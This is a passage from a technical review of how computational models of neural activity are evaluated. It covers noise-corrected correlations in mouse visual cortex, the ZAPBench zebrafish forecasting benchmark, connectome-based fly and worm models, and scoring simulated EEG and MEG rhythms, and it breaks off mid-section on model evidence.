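If a mouse watches the same video ten times, averaging a neuron's ten responses removes much of the noise but not all of it, so even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with the average. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, allow for this by dividing the model's correlation by the highest value it could reach, which they estimate with a formula from Schoppe and colleagues:

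$$CC_{\text{norm}} = \frac{CC_{\text{abs}}}{CC_{\max}}, \qquad CC_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{N\,\text{Var}(\bar{y}) - \overline{\text{Var}(y)}}{(N-1)\,\text{Var}(\bar{y})}}.$$

Here $y$ is the neuron's response over time on one repeat, $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $N$ repeats, and $\overline{\text{Var}(y)}$ is the variance of $y$ averaged over the repeats. $CC_{\text{abs}}$ is the ordinary correlation between the model's prediction and $\bar{y}$.

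The formula works because averaging affects signal and noise differently. As before, a single repeat has variance $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2$, from signal and noise. Averaging $N$ repeats keeps the signal but divides the noise variance by $N$. Putting both variances into the formula gives

$$CC_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2/N}},$$

which for a single repeat is the ceiling $\sqrt{\rho}$ from earlier.

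Suppose a neuron's responses to ten repeats have an average variance of 5, and the averaged response has a variance of 1.4. Then

$$CC_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{10 \times 1.4 - 5}{9 \times 1.4}} \approx 0.85.$$

A model that correlates with the averaged response at 0.60 has a corrected score of $0.60/0.85 \approx 0.71$. Squaring this gives about 0.5, the share of the repeatable variance that the model explains. The same model would correlate with a single repeat at only about 0.32. A paper could therefore report 0.32, 0.60 or 0.71 for the same predictions, depending on the comparison.

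Correcting a correlation score for a neuron's variability between repeats of a stimulus is unreliable when the neuron barely responds to that stimulus. With few repeats, the neuron's estimated signal variance can be close to zero, which inflates the score, or negative, which leaves it undefined. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that predicts half the true activity at every moment still scores 1. Because the score uses activity averaged over repeats, it doesn't test whether the model varies between repeats in the way the neuron does.

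### A model of mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. They built an artificial neural network with four parts. One part estimates what the mouse saw on the screen from the position of its eye, and another estimates the mouse's alertness from its running speed and pupil size. The largest part, the core, extracts features from the video. The fourth part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity from 512 of these features at one place in the visual field.

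The team trained the core on eight mice, with about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from the new mouse, the model reached a median corrected correlation of 0.65 on unseen natural videos. Models trained only on data from one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to reach that score in every animal.

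The harder test used five kinds of stimulus that were absent from all of the model's training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. The model with the shared core did better than the single-mouse models on all of them. For the striped patches, its median score passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video, while the single-mouse models needed over an hour. A score of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the repeatable variance, and 0.65 to about 42%, so the model still doesn't explain more than half of the repeatable variance in a typical neuron's activity.

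The model reproduced some properties of the neurons more accurately than these scores suggest. Many cells in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the preferred angle in the model differed from that in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees. For a broader group of 43% of the neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees.

Wang and colleagues also applied the model to the mouse used for the MICrONS project's cubic-millimetre map of visual cortex, described earlier. This mouse was not among the eight used to train the core. Each of its recording sessions provided an average of only 42 minutes of training data. Models trained on a single session reached median scores of 0.48 to 0.65, while those that used the shared core reached 0.58 to 0.76.

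By the definitions used here, the model is a simulation. It computes each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's behaviour, without representing any connections between the recorded neurons. Even so, its learned weights reflect some of the anatomy. A simple classifier given a neuron's 512 readout weights identified its visual area with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%) and its cell type, out of 11, with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). Recording quality varies with depth, which could have revealed the cell type, but the weights improved the cell-type prediction even when the classifier was also given the depth.

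A stricter test uses the model to design the stimuli. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a procedure for this called an inception loop. The researchers recorded neurons' responses to 5,100 natural images, trained a model on this data, used it to design new images and showed these to the same neurons. Designed images can reveal errors that natural images would miss, because the model must identify what each neuron responds to, not just features that tend to occur with it in photographs.

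All these scores concern fairly slow changes in activity. Wang and colleagues' microscope scanned the tissue six or seven times a second. They interpolated the results to match the video's 30 frames a second, but this added no information about what happened between scans.

### Forecasting activity in a zebrafish brain

The model of mouse cortex predicts how neurons respond to a video. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how well models can predict the next activity of most of a brain from its recent activity. It uses a larval zebrafish because the animal is transparent and is the only vertebrate in which researchers can record almost the entire brain cell by cell.

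The recording covers 71,721 cells in one six-day-old fish over two hours, with an image of the brain every 914 milliseconds. The team paralysed the fish and projected nine kinds of visual scene beneath it. In some, electrical signals from its tail nerves moved the scene as if the fish were swimming.

A model receives either the last 4 images (about 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes) and has to forecast the next 32, which is about 29 seconds. Its score is the mean absolute error at each step $h$ of the forecast:

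$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{A}^{t}_{h,n} - A^{t}_{h,n}\right|.$$

Here $A^t_{h,n}$ is the recorded activity of neuron $n$ at step $h$ of a forecast that starts at time $t$, $\hat{A}^t_{h,n}$ is the forecast, and $T$ is the set of test periods. Activity is the change in a cell's brightness relative to its resting brightness, so an error of 0.02 means 2% of the resting level. For eight of the scenes, the team used 70% of the recording for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. They used the ninth, in which the left and right halves of the view turned light or dark, only for testing.

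Lueckmann and colleagues tested four models that work on the cells' activity traces and one, a U-Net, that works directly on the three-dimensional video. They compared the models with two baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other uses no recent activity and predicts each neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the scene.

Most models beat both baselines, but the second was sometimes hard to beat. With 4 images of context and a forecast 32 steps ahead, only 53 of 120 model runs beat it. It was especially strong for flashing light, moving stripes and rotating patterns, which repeat regularly. Some of the recorded activity is therefore predictable from the experiment's schedule, and a model can use that regularity without representing how neurons affect each other.

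With the short context, the U-Net was the most accurate model, and its lead was largest for predictions one step ahead. With the long context, it and three of the trace models performed about equally well. One of these three predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past, so the others gained little from data from the rest of the brain. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about a circuit from such models. On the ninth scene, the U-Net kept its lead only for predictions one step ahead.

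Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, later used a language model to write, score and repeatedly revise forecasting programs. With the short context, the best program beat every ZAPBench entry except when predicting one step ahead, where a second program written for that case did best. Both programs summarize information from the whole brain to help predict each neuron's activity. They trained in under two hours on one graphics processor, while the U-Net had needed 36 hours on 16 much faster ones.

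The gains are small in absolute terms. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, reports that the U-Net's error was 0.0182 when predicting one step ahead with the short context. His company's program-writing system matched that error, and the model of Aygün and colleagues reached 0.0176, about 3% lower. Lueckmann and colleagues say that the lowest achievable error is unknown, so no one can calculate how much of the possible improvement over the baseline these models have achieved.

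An absolute error of 0.0182 can also make a forecast seem more accurate than it is. Suppose 95% of neurons are silent at some moment and the other 5% are 30% brighter than at rest. A forecast of complete silence then has an error of only 0.015, although it misses all the activity. For any neuron that is silent more than half the time, silence is the constant forecast with the lowest mean absolute error. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that mean absolute error captures little of how activity is distributed, and suggest adding other measures, such as whether the forecast fluctuates at the same speeds as the real brain.

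Aygün and colleagues also tried a more biological model, using the Jaxley simulator. They gave each neuron a single compartment with ion channels, whose properties the program adjusted according to the neuron's recent activity. Instead of modeling synapses, they used a learned network to correct the output of all the neurons together. This model was competitive with the trace models but did not beat the U-Net. Its score is weak evidence of whether the ion channels are right, since the learned parts can compensate for errors in them.

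### What one sample a second cannot show

The ZAPBench recording has 1.09 images a second, and the fastest-firing neurons in a zebrafish can produce about a hundred spikes between one image and the next. The calcium indicator is in the cell's nucleus, where its glow changes more slowly than calcium elsewhere in the cell. Five spikes in a rapid burst and five spread over half a second can therefore look much the same. At this imaging rate, the recording cannot faithfully represent any rhythm faster than about 0.55 cycles a second, which excludes most of the brain waves that EEG measures.

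The recording also can't show which neuron fired first. If neuron A makes neuron B fire 5 milliseconds later, both brighten in the same image, just as they would if B drove A or a third cell drove both. The recorded order can even be reversed, because the microscope scans 72 layers one after another at about 13 milliseconds each, so it records cells at the top and bottom of the brain nearly a second apart.

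A perfect ZAPBench score would thus show that a model has the right average activity, which is level 3 of the detail scale described earlier, but not that it has the right individual spikes, which define level 4. The benchmark's data also come from only one animal, and the microscope missed some cells on the underside of the brain. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on this fish to predict activity less well in other fish.

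The same fish should eventually provide a much stronger test. After the recording, the team imaged its brain with an electron microscope and identified about 190,000 cell bodies, including some that don't belong to neurons. A preliminary alignment matched about 45,000 of them to the activity recording. Once people have finished correcting the wiring map, models will be able to use it to predict activity in the same brain.

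A model that forecasts neural activity more accurately may not have the right mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) proposes to examine this in a simulated zebrafish, whose mechanism is known because people programmed it. The paper scores each model on its forecasts, including those for an unfamiliar kind of stimulus, and separately on whether the model recovers the known connections. Its working assumption is that low error on the unfamiliar stimulus is good evidence of the right mechanism.

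### Fruit-fly models built from the connectome

The fruit fly allows the opposite approach, because its wiring is known but no comparable recording of the mapped brain's activity exists. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled 127,400 neurons of the fly's central brain as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, without training the model on any neural activity. When a neuron spikes, it changes the voltage of each downstream neuron in proportion to the number of synapses it makes onto that neuron, and its transmitter determines whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

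For a neuron with voltage $v$ and input $g$, the equations are

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau},$$

where $V_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 millivolts, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Each spike adds 0.275 millivolts to $g$ for every excitatory synapse through which it arrives, or subtracts it for every inhibitory one. This number is the model's only free parameter, as the others come from earlier research. Because the input decays faster than the voltage can follow, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 millivolts. A single spike can therefore trigger another neuron only through about 160 synapses or more, and weaker connections need several spikes close together.

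The model's wiring was measured, and software predicted its transmitters from microscope images. The rest of the model relies on strong assumptions, including that all neurons have the same electrical properties, that they have no shape, and that none fires without input. The model omits direct electrical connections between cells, neurons that don't spike, and hormone-like signals that spread over long distances. Its neurons differ only in their connections and transmitters, so it arguably falls short of a minimal brain emulation, which has to distinguish cell types.

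Shiu and colleagues first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its base. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9.

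The largest test covered 106 cell types. The team genetically modified flies so that light would activate one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The table compares the results with the model's predictions for each type firing 50 times a second.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

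The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused any movement, so a baseline that always predicts "no movement" would be right for 87% of them. On a scale where this baseline scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, the model scores about 0.64. That is still a good result for a model with one free parameter, though it depends partly on the chosen firing rate. At 200 spikes a second, the model made five more false predictions of movement.

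The most convincing evidence comes from predictions that the team made first and then tested in living flies:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, suppresses feeding on weak sugar but cannot stop feeding on strong sugar | Both parts correct |
| Two cell types, Fudog and Zorro, respond to water | Both did |
| Silencing any of six cell types reduces the response to water | Correct for five |
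| Silencing any of five other types does not | Correct for four |
| One group of touch-sensitive antennal neurons (JO-CE) strongly activates a cell that triggers grooming, but another (JO-F) does not | Correct |

The first prediction was surprising because researchers had thought that the Ir94e neurons attracted flies to food. The last could not have come from counting synapses, because JO-F neurons have 78 synapses onto the grooming cell and JO-CE neurons have 103, which suggests that both should activate it. In the model, JO-F neurons also excite three cells that inhibit the grooming cell. Removing those cells from the model let the JO-F neurons activate the grooming cell, but no one had yet tried this in a fly.

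Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct. Excluding the screen of 106 cell types, 84% were correct. The errors mostly came from the model's assumptions. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting a cell that inhibits feeding. In the model, that second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, appears to act through a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that the model leaves out.

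These are mostly yes-or-no predictions about which cells take part in a response. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and its precise timing may be poor too. The model also has no body, unlike Eon Systems' later embodied fly. Its success shows that wiring and transmitters explain much of how short paths from sensation to movement work. The model would probably do much worse at forecasting a fly's activity over the next 30 seconds, because its neurons all stop firing soon after the input ends unless they keep exciting each other.

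Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt differently with the unknown properties of neurons and synapses. They built a network from the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. They then set its 734 free parameters by training it to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neurons. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties and that the circuit's function is to detect motion.

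The activity of the trained model's neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to light turning on or off and which respond to a particular direction of movement. These data were held out, but they already existed when the team built the model, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments Shiu and colleagues did after making their predictions. Training can end in different solutions, so the team trained 50 networks and compared them.

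Shiu and colleagues point out that this method needs a clearly defined task. Motion detection is one of the best-understood functions of any insect circuit, but nobody can say as precisely what the circuits in most of the brain compute. The feeding model doesn't need a task, but it has to treat all neurons as electrically identical.

### Why the worm has no accepted emulation

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk describes attempts to turn that map into a working model. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that reacted to virtual pokes on the head. Nobody had measured the electrical characteristics of the worm's connections, so the group used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction.

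OpenWorm, an open-source project that began around 2011, aimed to model the whole animal, but according to the essay there was no substantial progress towards a scientific model of the brain in the following decade. David Dalrymple planned to collect the missing data by stimulating neurons with light thousands of times. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025, according to the essay.

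The main obstacle is that the worm's map, like all wiring maps, leaves out properties of cells and synapses. It doesn't even show reliably whether a connection excites or inhibits. If two neurons excite each other, activity in one tends to spread to the other, but if they inhibit each other, the more active one tends to silence the other. Both circuits look the same on a wiring diagram.

For decades, researchers could measure such properties only with patch clamps, on about three neurons at a time. White's map also combined parts of five worms, and the same neuron can differ in size and electrical properties between animals. The essay argues that fast microscopes and better calcium indicators can now provide the missing data, but that this will take recordings from thousands of worms.

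The simplifications that worked for the fly's feeding circuit are also less suitable for the worm. Most of the worm's neurons signal with graded voltages, and it makes much use of electrical connections and neuropeptides. The model of Shiu and colleagues omits all three. They cite evidence that the worm's wiring alone predicts poorly how activity spreads from a stimulated neuron. So although the worm has few neurons, each may need a more detailed description than a fly neuron does in the feeding model.

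Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with the real wiring of the worm *C. elegans* and a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. One such model, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024), connects neurons with realistic shapes to a soft body in a three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm moved towards an attractive target along a zigzag path, as real worms do. But many different controllers could steer a body along such a path, so the match is weak evidence that the individual neurons are modelled accurately.

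Other researchers have fitted models to recorded neural activity. In *Connectome-constrained Latent Variable Model of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) withheld the recordings of some worm neurons and predicted them from the rest. Models that used the connectome did significantly better than models that did not. This is direct evidence that the connectome helps, though it is not sufficient by itself.

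Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. The essay's standard is that a simulated worm should behave like a real one in the same surroundings, respond the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and not become less like the real animal over time. By that standard, the fly model of Shiu and colleagues would not qualify as a simulation of a fly either. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria, though there are proposals for combined sets of tests. So even if a worm model reproduces crawling or predicts the activity of some recorded neurons, there is no agreed way to decide whether it has succeeded.

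## How are simulated waves scored against EEG, MEG and implanted electrodes?

Recordings from the human brain rarely show single cells, so researchers test models of human circuits mostly against signals that combine the activity of many cells, such as EEG, MEG and local field potentials from implanted electrodes. These signals are smooth and often rhythmic, so a model can easily match them with the wrong mechanism. For example, two 10 Hz rhythms look alike even if different mechanisms produce them. Each of the usual scores also discards part of the signal, so a model can do well on one and fail another.

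### How a neural mass model produces a 10 Hz rhythm

The simplest models of brain waves are neural mass models, which describe the average activity of a population of neurons with a few equations. Jansen and Rit published one of the best known in 1995. It represents a column of cortex as three populations: pyramidal cells, excitatory interneurons and inhibitory interneurons (interneurons connect mainly to nearby cells). The pyramidal cells excite both kinds of interneuron, which send excitation and inhibition back to them.

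Bastiaens, Momi and Griffiths (2025), in *A comprehensive investigation of intracortical and corticothalamic models of the alpha rhythm*, describe two conversions that models of this family share. The first turns the rate of incoming spikes into an average voltage. A single pulse of excitatory input produces the voltage

$$h(t) = A\,a\,t\,e^{-at},$$

which peaks after a time $1/a$ and then fades. Inhibitory input has the same form, with constants $B$ and $b$. The second conversion turns the average voltage $v$ into a firing rate along an S-shaped curve:

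$$S(v) = \frac{v_{\max}}{1 + e^{r(v_0 - v)}}.$$

Linking the three populations gives the full model:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ddot{y}_0 &= A a\,S(y_1 - y_2) - 2a\,\dot{y}_0 - a^2 y_0,\\
\ddot{y}_1 &= A a\,[P + C_2\,S(C_1 y_0)] - 2a\,\dot{y}_1 - a^2 y_1,\\
\ddot{y}_2 &= B b\,C_4\,S(C_3 y_0) - 2b\,\dot{y}_2 - b^2 y_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $y_0$ is the voltage that pyramidal firing produces in the interneurons, before scaling by $C_1$ or $C_3$. The excitatory and inhibitory voltages in the pyramidal cells are $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $P$ is input from the rest of the brain. The difference $y_1 - y_2$ represents the EEG, because pyramidal cells generate most of that signal. *Mathematical frameworks for oscillatory network dynamics in neuroscience* (2015) lists the usual values: $A = 3.25$ and $B = 22$ millivolts, $a = 100$ and $b = 50$ per second, and a maximum firing rate of 5 spikes per second, with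 half that rate reached at 6 millivolts. The connection strengths are $C_1 = 135$, $C_2 = 0.8C_1$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 0.25C_1$.

When the pyramidal voltage rises, the pyramidal cells fire more and excite the interneurons, whose voltage responds within about 10 milliseconds. The excitatory interneurons raise the pyramidal voltage further. The inhibitory effect takes about twice as long to build up and then pulls the voltage down. The pyramidal cells fire less, the interneurons lose their input, the inhibition fades, and the outside input raises the voltage again.

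A short calculation shows why the cycle takes about a tenth of a second. The inhibitory loop sustains a rhythm if its effect comes back half a cycle late, so that a peak in the voltage deepens the next trough. For a wave of angular frequency $\omega$, the excitatory synapse adds a delay of $2\arctan(\omega/a)$ and the inhibitory one $2\arctan(\omega/b)$. These add up to half a cycle, $\pi$, when

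$$\omega = \sqrt{ab} = \sqrt{100 \times 50} \approx 71 \text{ radians per second},$$

which is 11.3 Hz. This leaves out the excitatory loop, but it comes close to the 10.8 Hz that Bastiaens and colleagues found when they simulated the full model.

The rhythm also depends on the input. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025) shows that the voltage settles at a fixed value when a constant input is low. At intermediate inputs, it can either settle or oscillate, depending on where it starts. At higher inputs it always oscillates, and at still higher inputs it settles again. Some models of this kind need random input to keep the rhythm from dying out. Both these models and those that oscillate on their own can produce a peak near 10 Hz.

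### A model built from individual cells

*Human Neocortical Neurosolver (HNN), a new software tool* (Neymotin, Daniels and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for working out which cells and circuits produced an EEG or MEG signal. The program's standard network has 100 pyramidal neurons with branching dendrites in each of two layers of cortex, and one simpler inhibitory neuron for every three pyramidal neurons.

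The program adds up the current flowing along the pyramidal dendrites, so its output is a current dipole in ampere-metres, the same unit researchers get when they trace MEG signals back to a source in the brain. The Jansen-Rit model produces an average voltage instead, so the modeller has to choose a factor to convert it into a dipole.

The Neurosolver doesn't simulate the rest of the brain, so users supply the input from it as spike trains, which arrive by two routes. One route excites the lower dendrites, like input from the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), and drives current up towards the surface of the cortex. The other excites the top of the dendrites, like feedback from other parts of the cortex, and drives current down. Neymotin and colleagues based the cells and connections largely on animal studies and left them fixed. To match human recordings, they originally tuned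 only the timing and strength of the incoming spikes.

In *Next generation Human Neocortical Neurosolver model*, Duecker, Soplata and colleagues (2026) have since retuned the model's cells and synapses to recordings from human tissue. The model's pyramidal cells also produce dendritic calcium spikes, which Næss and colleagues found can contribute far more to the EEG than ordinary spikes.

### Averaged evoked responses

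An evoked response is the signal that follows a stimulus, such as a sound or a tap on the finger. It is usually much smaller than the brain's ongoing activity, so researchers average many repeats. If the ongoing activity is unrelated to the stimulus, averaging 100 repeats reduces it about tenfold. A modeller can then compare the simulated average with the recorded one using the root-mean-square error or a correlation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can't show whether the simulated amplitude is right.

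Neymotin and colleagues demonstrated the Neurosolver on the MEG response to a tap on the middle finger, so light that people noticed it only half the time. They averaged the response over the detected taps and traced it to the part of the cortex that handles touch. The model closely reproduced this average with three inputs: one to the lower dendrites about 25 milliseconds after the tap, one to the upper dendrites at 60 milliseconds, and another to the lower dendrites at 125 milliseconds. Recordings from monkeys had suggested this order. But the team adjusted the timing and strength of the inputs to fit the same average they used to score the model, so the close match does not test whether the model can predict held-out data.

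Amplitude was an even weaker test, because the program multiplies its output by whatever factor makes the simulated and recorded amplitudes agree, which can hide large errors. For the tap, the factor was 3,000, which implies that 600,000 pyramidal neurons took part. Neymotin and colleagues call this consistent with experiments, but elsewhere in the paper they estimate that a typical evoked response involves tens of thousands. For a 10 Hz rhythm, their factor implies 60 million neurons, while their general estimate for such rhythms is about a million.

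Averaging also shrinks any activity that isn't synchronized with the stimulus. If a 10 Hz wave starts at a random point of its cycle in each of 100 repeats, only about a tenth of its amplitude remains in the average. A model that lacks the wave would match the average almost as well as one that has it. If the timing of the response varies between repeats, the average is lower and wider than any single response, so a model can match the average with a slow response that never occurs in the brain.

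### Power spectra

Spontaneous rhythms have no stimulus to set their timing, so modellers cannot expect the simulated and recorded waveforms to line up. They compare power spectra instead. A power spectrum shows how much power a signal has at each frequency when it is written as a sum of sine waves. In EEG, rhythms appear as peaks on top of a background that falls roughly as $1/f^{\beta}$, where $f$ is the frequency and a larger $\beta$ means a steeper background.

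Bastiaens and colleagues compared four well-known models with EEG from people at rest. They looked for the alpha rhythm, a wave of 8 to 12 Hz that is strongest at the back of the head when the eyes are closed. The first three models in the table represent only the cortex, while the last also includes the thalamus.

| | Peak frequency | Slope below the peak | Slope above the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
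| Jansen-Rit | 10.8 Hz | 0.39 | 4.04 |
| Moran-David-Friston | 8.8 Hz | 0.10 | 5.50 |
| Liley-Wright | 11.6 Hz | 0.48 | 2.46 |
| Robinson-Rennie-Wright | 9.5 Hz | 1.64 | 3.78 |
| Human EEG | About 10 Hz | 1.36 | 1.48 |

All four models pass a test on peak frequency, but none matches the slope of the EEG spectrum above the peak. Doubling the frequency reduces the background power by a factor of about 2.8 in the EEG and about 16 in the Jansen-Rit model.

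The steep slope probably comes from the model's synapses. At high frequencies, a synapse with the response $h(t)$ scales a wave's amplitude in proportion to $1/f^2$, so power falls as $1/f^4$. If the input is white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, the output must have a slope of about 4, whatever the connection strengths. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the EEG slopes are averages over the whole cortex, and the slope above the peak tends to be steeper at the back of the head. Bastiaens and colleagues also used standard parameter values instead of fitting the models to the recordings.

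With the Neurosolver, matching a spectrum led to something more testable. Neymotin and colleagues describe a spontaneous rhythm, recorded by MEG from the touch area in ten people, with peaks in the alpha and beta (15 to 29 Hz) ranges. When they sent 10 Hz bursts of spikes into the model by both routes, half a cycle apart, it produced only alpha waves. When the bursts arrived together on average and the upper input was stronger, the model also produced brief beta waves, and its spectrum came closer to the recorded one.

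Many mechanisms could produce two peaks in the spectrum. But this model also predicted that current flows down the pyramidal dendrites during a beta wave, and researchers then confirmed this in mice and monkeys with electrodes that spanned the layers of the cortex. This is much better evidence for the mechanism than the match to the spectrum, because the spectrum doesn't show which way the current flows.

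### Phase and the direction of travel

A power spectrum contains no information about when a wave peaks. Take two 10 Hz sine waves with an amplitude of 1, one of them delayed by a time $\tau$. Their spectra are identical, but their correlation over whole cycles is $\cos(2\pi \times 10\,\tau)$, with $\tau$ in seconds:

| Delay | Spectra | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | Phase locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
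| 0 ms | Identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 ms | Identical | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50 ms | Identical | −1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 100 ms | Identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As with late spikes, a flat line gets a lower error (0.71) than a perfect rhythm that is 25 milliseconds late. A rhythm that is 100 milliseconds late gets a perfect score because the delay is exactly one cycle. A 25-millisecond delay is a real error in a response to a tap, but not in a spontaneous rhythm, because the model has no information about when the brain's cycle began.

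The last column of the table uses the phase-locking value, which measures whether two signals keep a constant distance within the cycle. If $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$ are the phases of the two signals on repeat $n$ out of $N$, it is

$$\text{PLV} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i(\phi_n - \psi_n)}\right|.$$

The phase-locking value is 1 if the phase difference is the same in every repeat, however large it is, and close to 0 if the difference is random and there are many repeats. With few repeats the value is too high. For unrelated signals, it averages about 0.28 over ten repeats and 0.09 over 100. Coherence is a similar measure that gives more weight to repeats with large waves. For spontaneous activity, it is useful to compare pairs of regions, because two regions that lock their phases in the brain should also do so in the model.

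Signal mixing at the scalp can make unconnected regions look connected, and it also creates false phase locking. Modellers can pass the simulated activity through a forward model so that the simulated and recorded signals contain the same false locking. But a model can then match the locking between neighbouring electrodes merely because its forward model is right.

In *NeuroDyn-EEG*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Jansen-Rit model to 90 connected brain regions and trained a neural network on simulated EEG to estimate 991 model parameters from a 19-electrode recording. They then ran the model with these estimates and compared the spectrum and phase of its output with those of the original EEG. They report that the model kept some of the large-scale rhythmic structure. Since the parameters came from the same recording, the comparison measures fit, not prediction.

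Waves can also travel across the cortex, so that each electrode peaks slightly later than the one before. Researchers find the direction by measuring the phase at every electrode and fitting a plane to the values. The wave travels in the direction in which the delay grows fastest. If a 10 Hz wave lags by 18 degrees at an electrode 1 centimetre further along, it takes 5 milliseconds to cover that distance and moves at 2 metres a second. The score is the angle between the simulated and recorded directions, which does not depend on the size of the wave.

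Reversing the direction of a steady wave changes the sign of the phase differences between electrodes, but not the spectrum at each electrode or the correlation, coherence and phase locking between each pair. A model in which activity runs from the back of the brain to the front could therefore pass all the tests that don't measure this sign, even if the real wave runs from front to back.

Neural field models treat the cortex as a continuous sheet, so they can produce travelling waves, whereas a single neural mass can't because it has no spatial extent. At the scalp, two fixed sources that peak one after the other may look like a single moving wave, so electrodes placed directly on the cortex measure a wave's direction more reliably.

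### Why smooth signals correlate by chance

In a smooth signal, each sample is close to the one before, so a thousand samples contain much less information than a thousand independent measurements. *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences*, an ocean-science paper, uses a standard correction. Apart from a small adjustment for degrees of freedom, the effective number of samples is

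$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of each signal with itself one sample later. If both are 0.95 and there are 1,000 samples,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 1000 \times \frac{1 - 0.9025}{1 + 0.9025} \approx 51.$$

Correlations between unrelated signals vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 1,000 independent samples and about 0.14 for 51. A correlation of 0.2 between model and recording would be overwhelming evidence that they are related if it came from 1,000 samples, but it could easily arise by chance with 51.

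The formula suits signals whose similarity to their own past fades steadily. Rhythms need the more general version in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, which uses the autocorrelation at every delay. Suppose two unrelated 10 Hz rhythms each drift out of step with their own past over about half a second. Ten seconds of recording at 1,000 samples a second then gives 10,000 samples but only about 40 effective ones. Sampling faster would not raise the effective number, which depends on how long the recording lasts and how quickly the rhythms drift.

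Phase-randomised surrogate data are a control that needs no such formula. Surrogate data here are scrambled copies of a recording, though developers also use the term for traces from a known model. To make a copy, a program splits the recording into sine waves, keeps the amplitude of each, gives each a random phase and adds them up again. The copy has the same spectrum as the original, and so the same smoothness and rhythms, but its peaks come at different times. The researcher makes perhaps 999 copies and correlates the model's output with each. If the real recording scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 1,000.

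This control works best for signals whose statistical properties stay the same throughout the recording. An evoked response is concentrated in the first few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus, and scrambling spreads it over the whole recording, so a model could beat the scrambled copies just by producing a bump at about the right time. A response to a different stimulus would be a stricter control. Scrambled copies also can't test a match between spectra, because their spectra are identical to the original's, which means a signal can get a perfect spectral score without any model of a circuit.

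### Ranking models by evidence

Dynamic causal modelling ranks several models of the same recording instead of scoring one model against it. A researcher might propose two networks for the response to a sound, one with feedback from the frontal cortex to the auditory cortex and one without. For EEG, the networks usually consist of neural masses similar to Jansen and Rit's, with a forward model that converts their activity into voltages at the scalp.

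The ranking uses the model evidence, which *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* defines as the probability of the data under a particular model. To calculate it, one averages over all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand, known as the prior. Since the exact average is usually too hard to compute, the method uses an approximation called the free energy:

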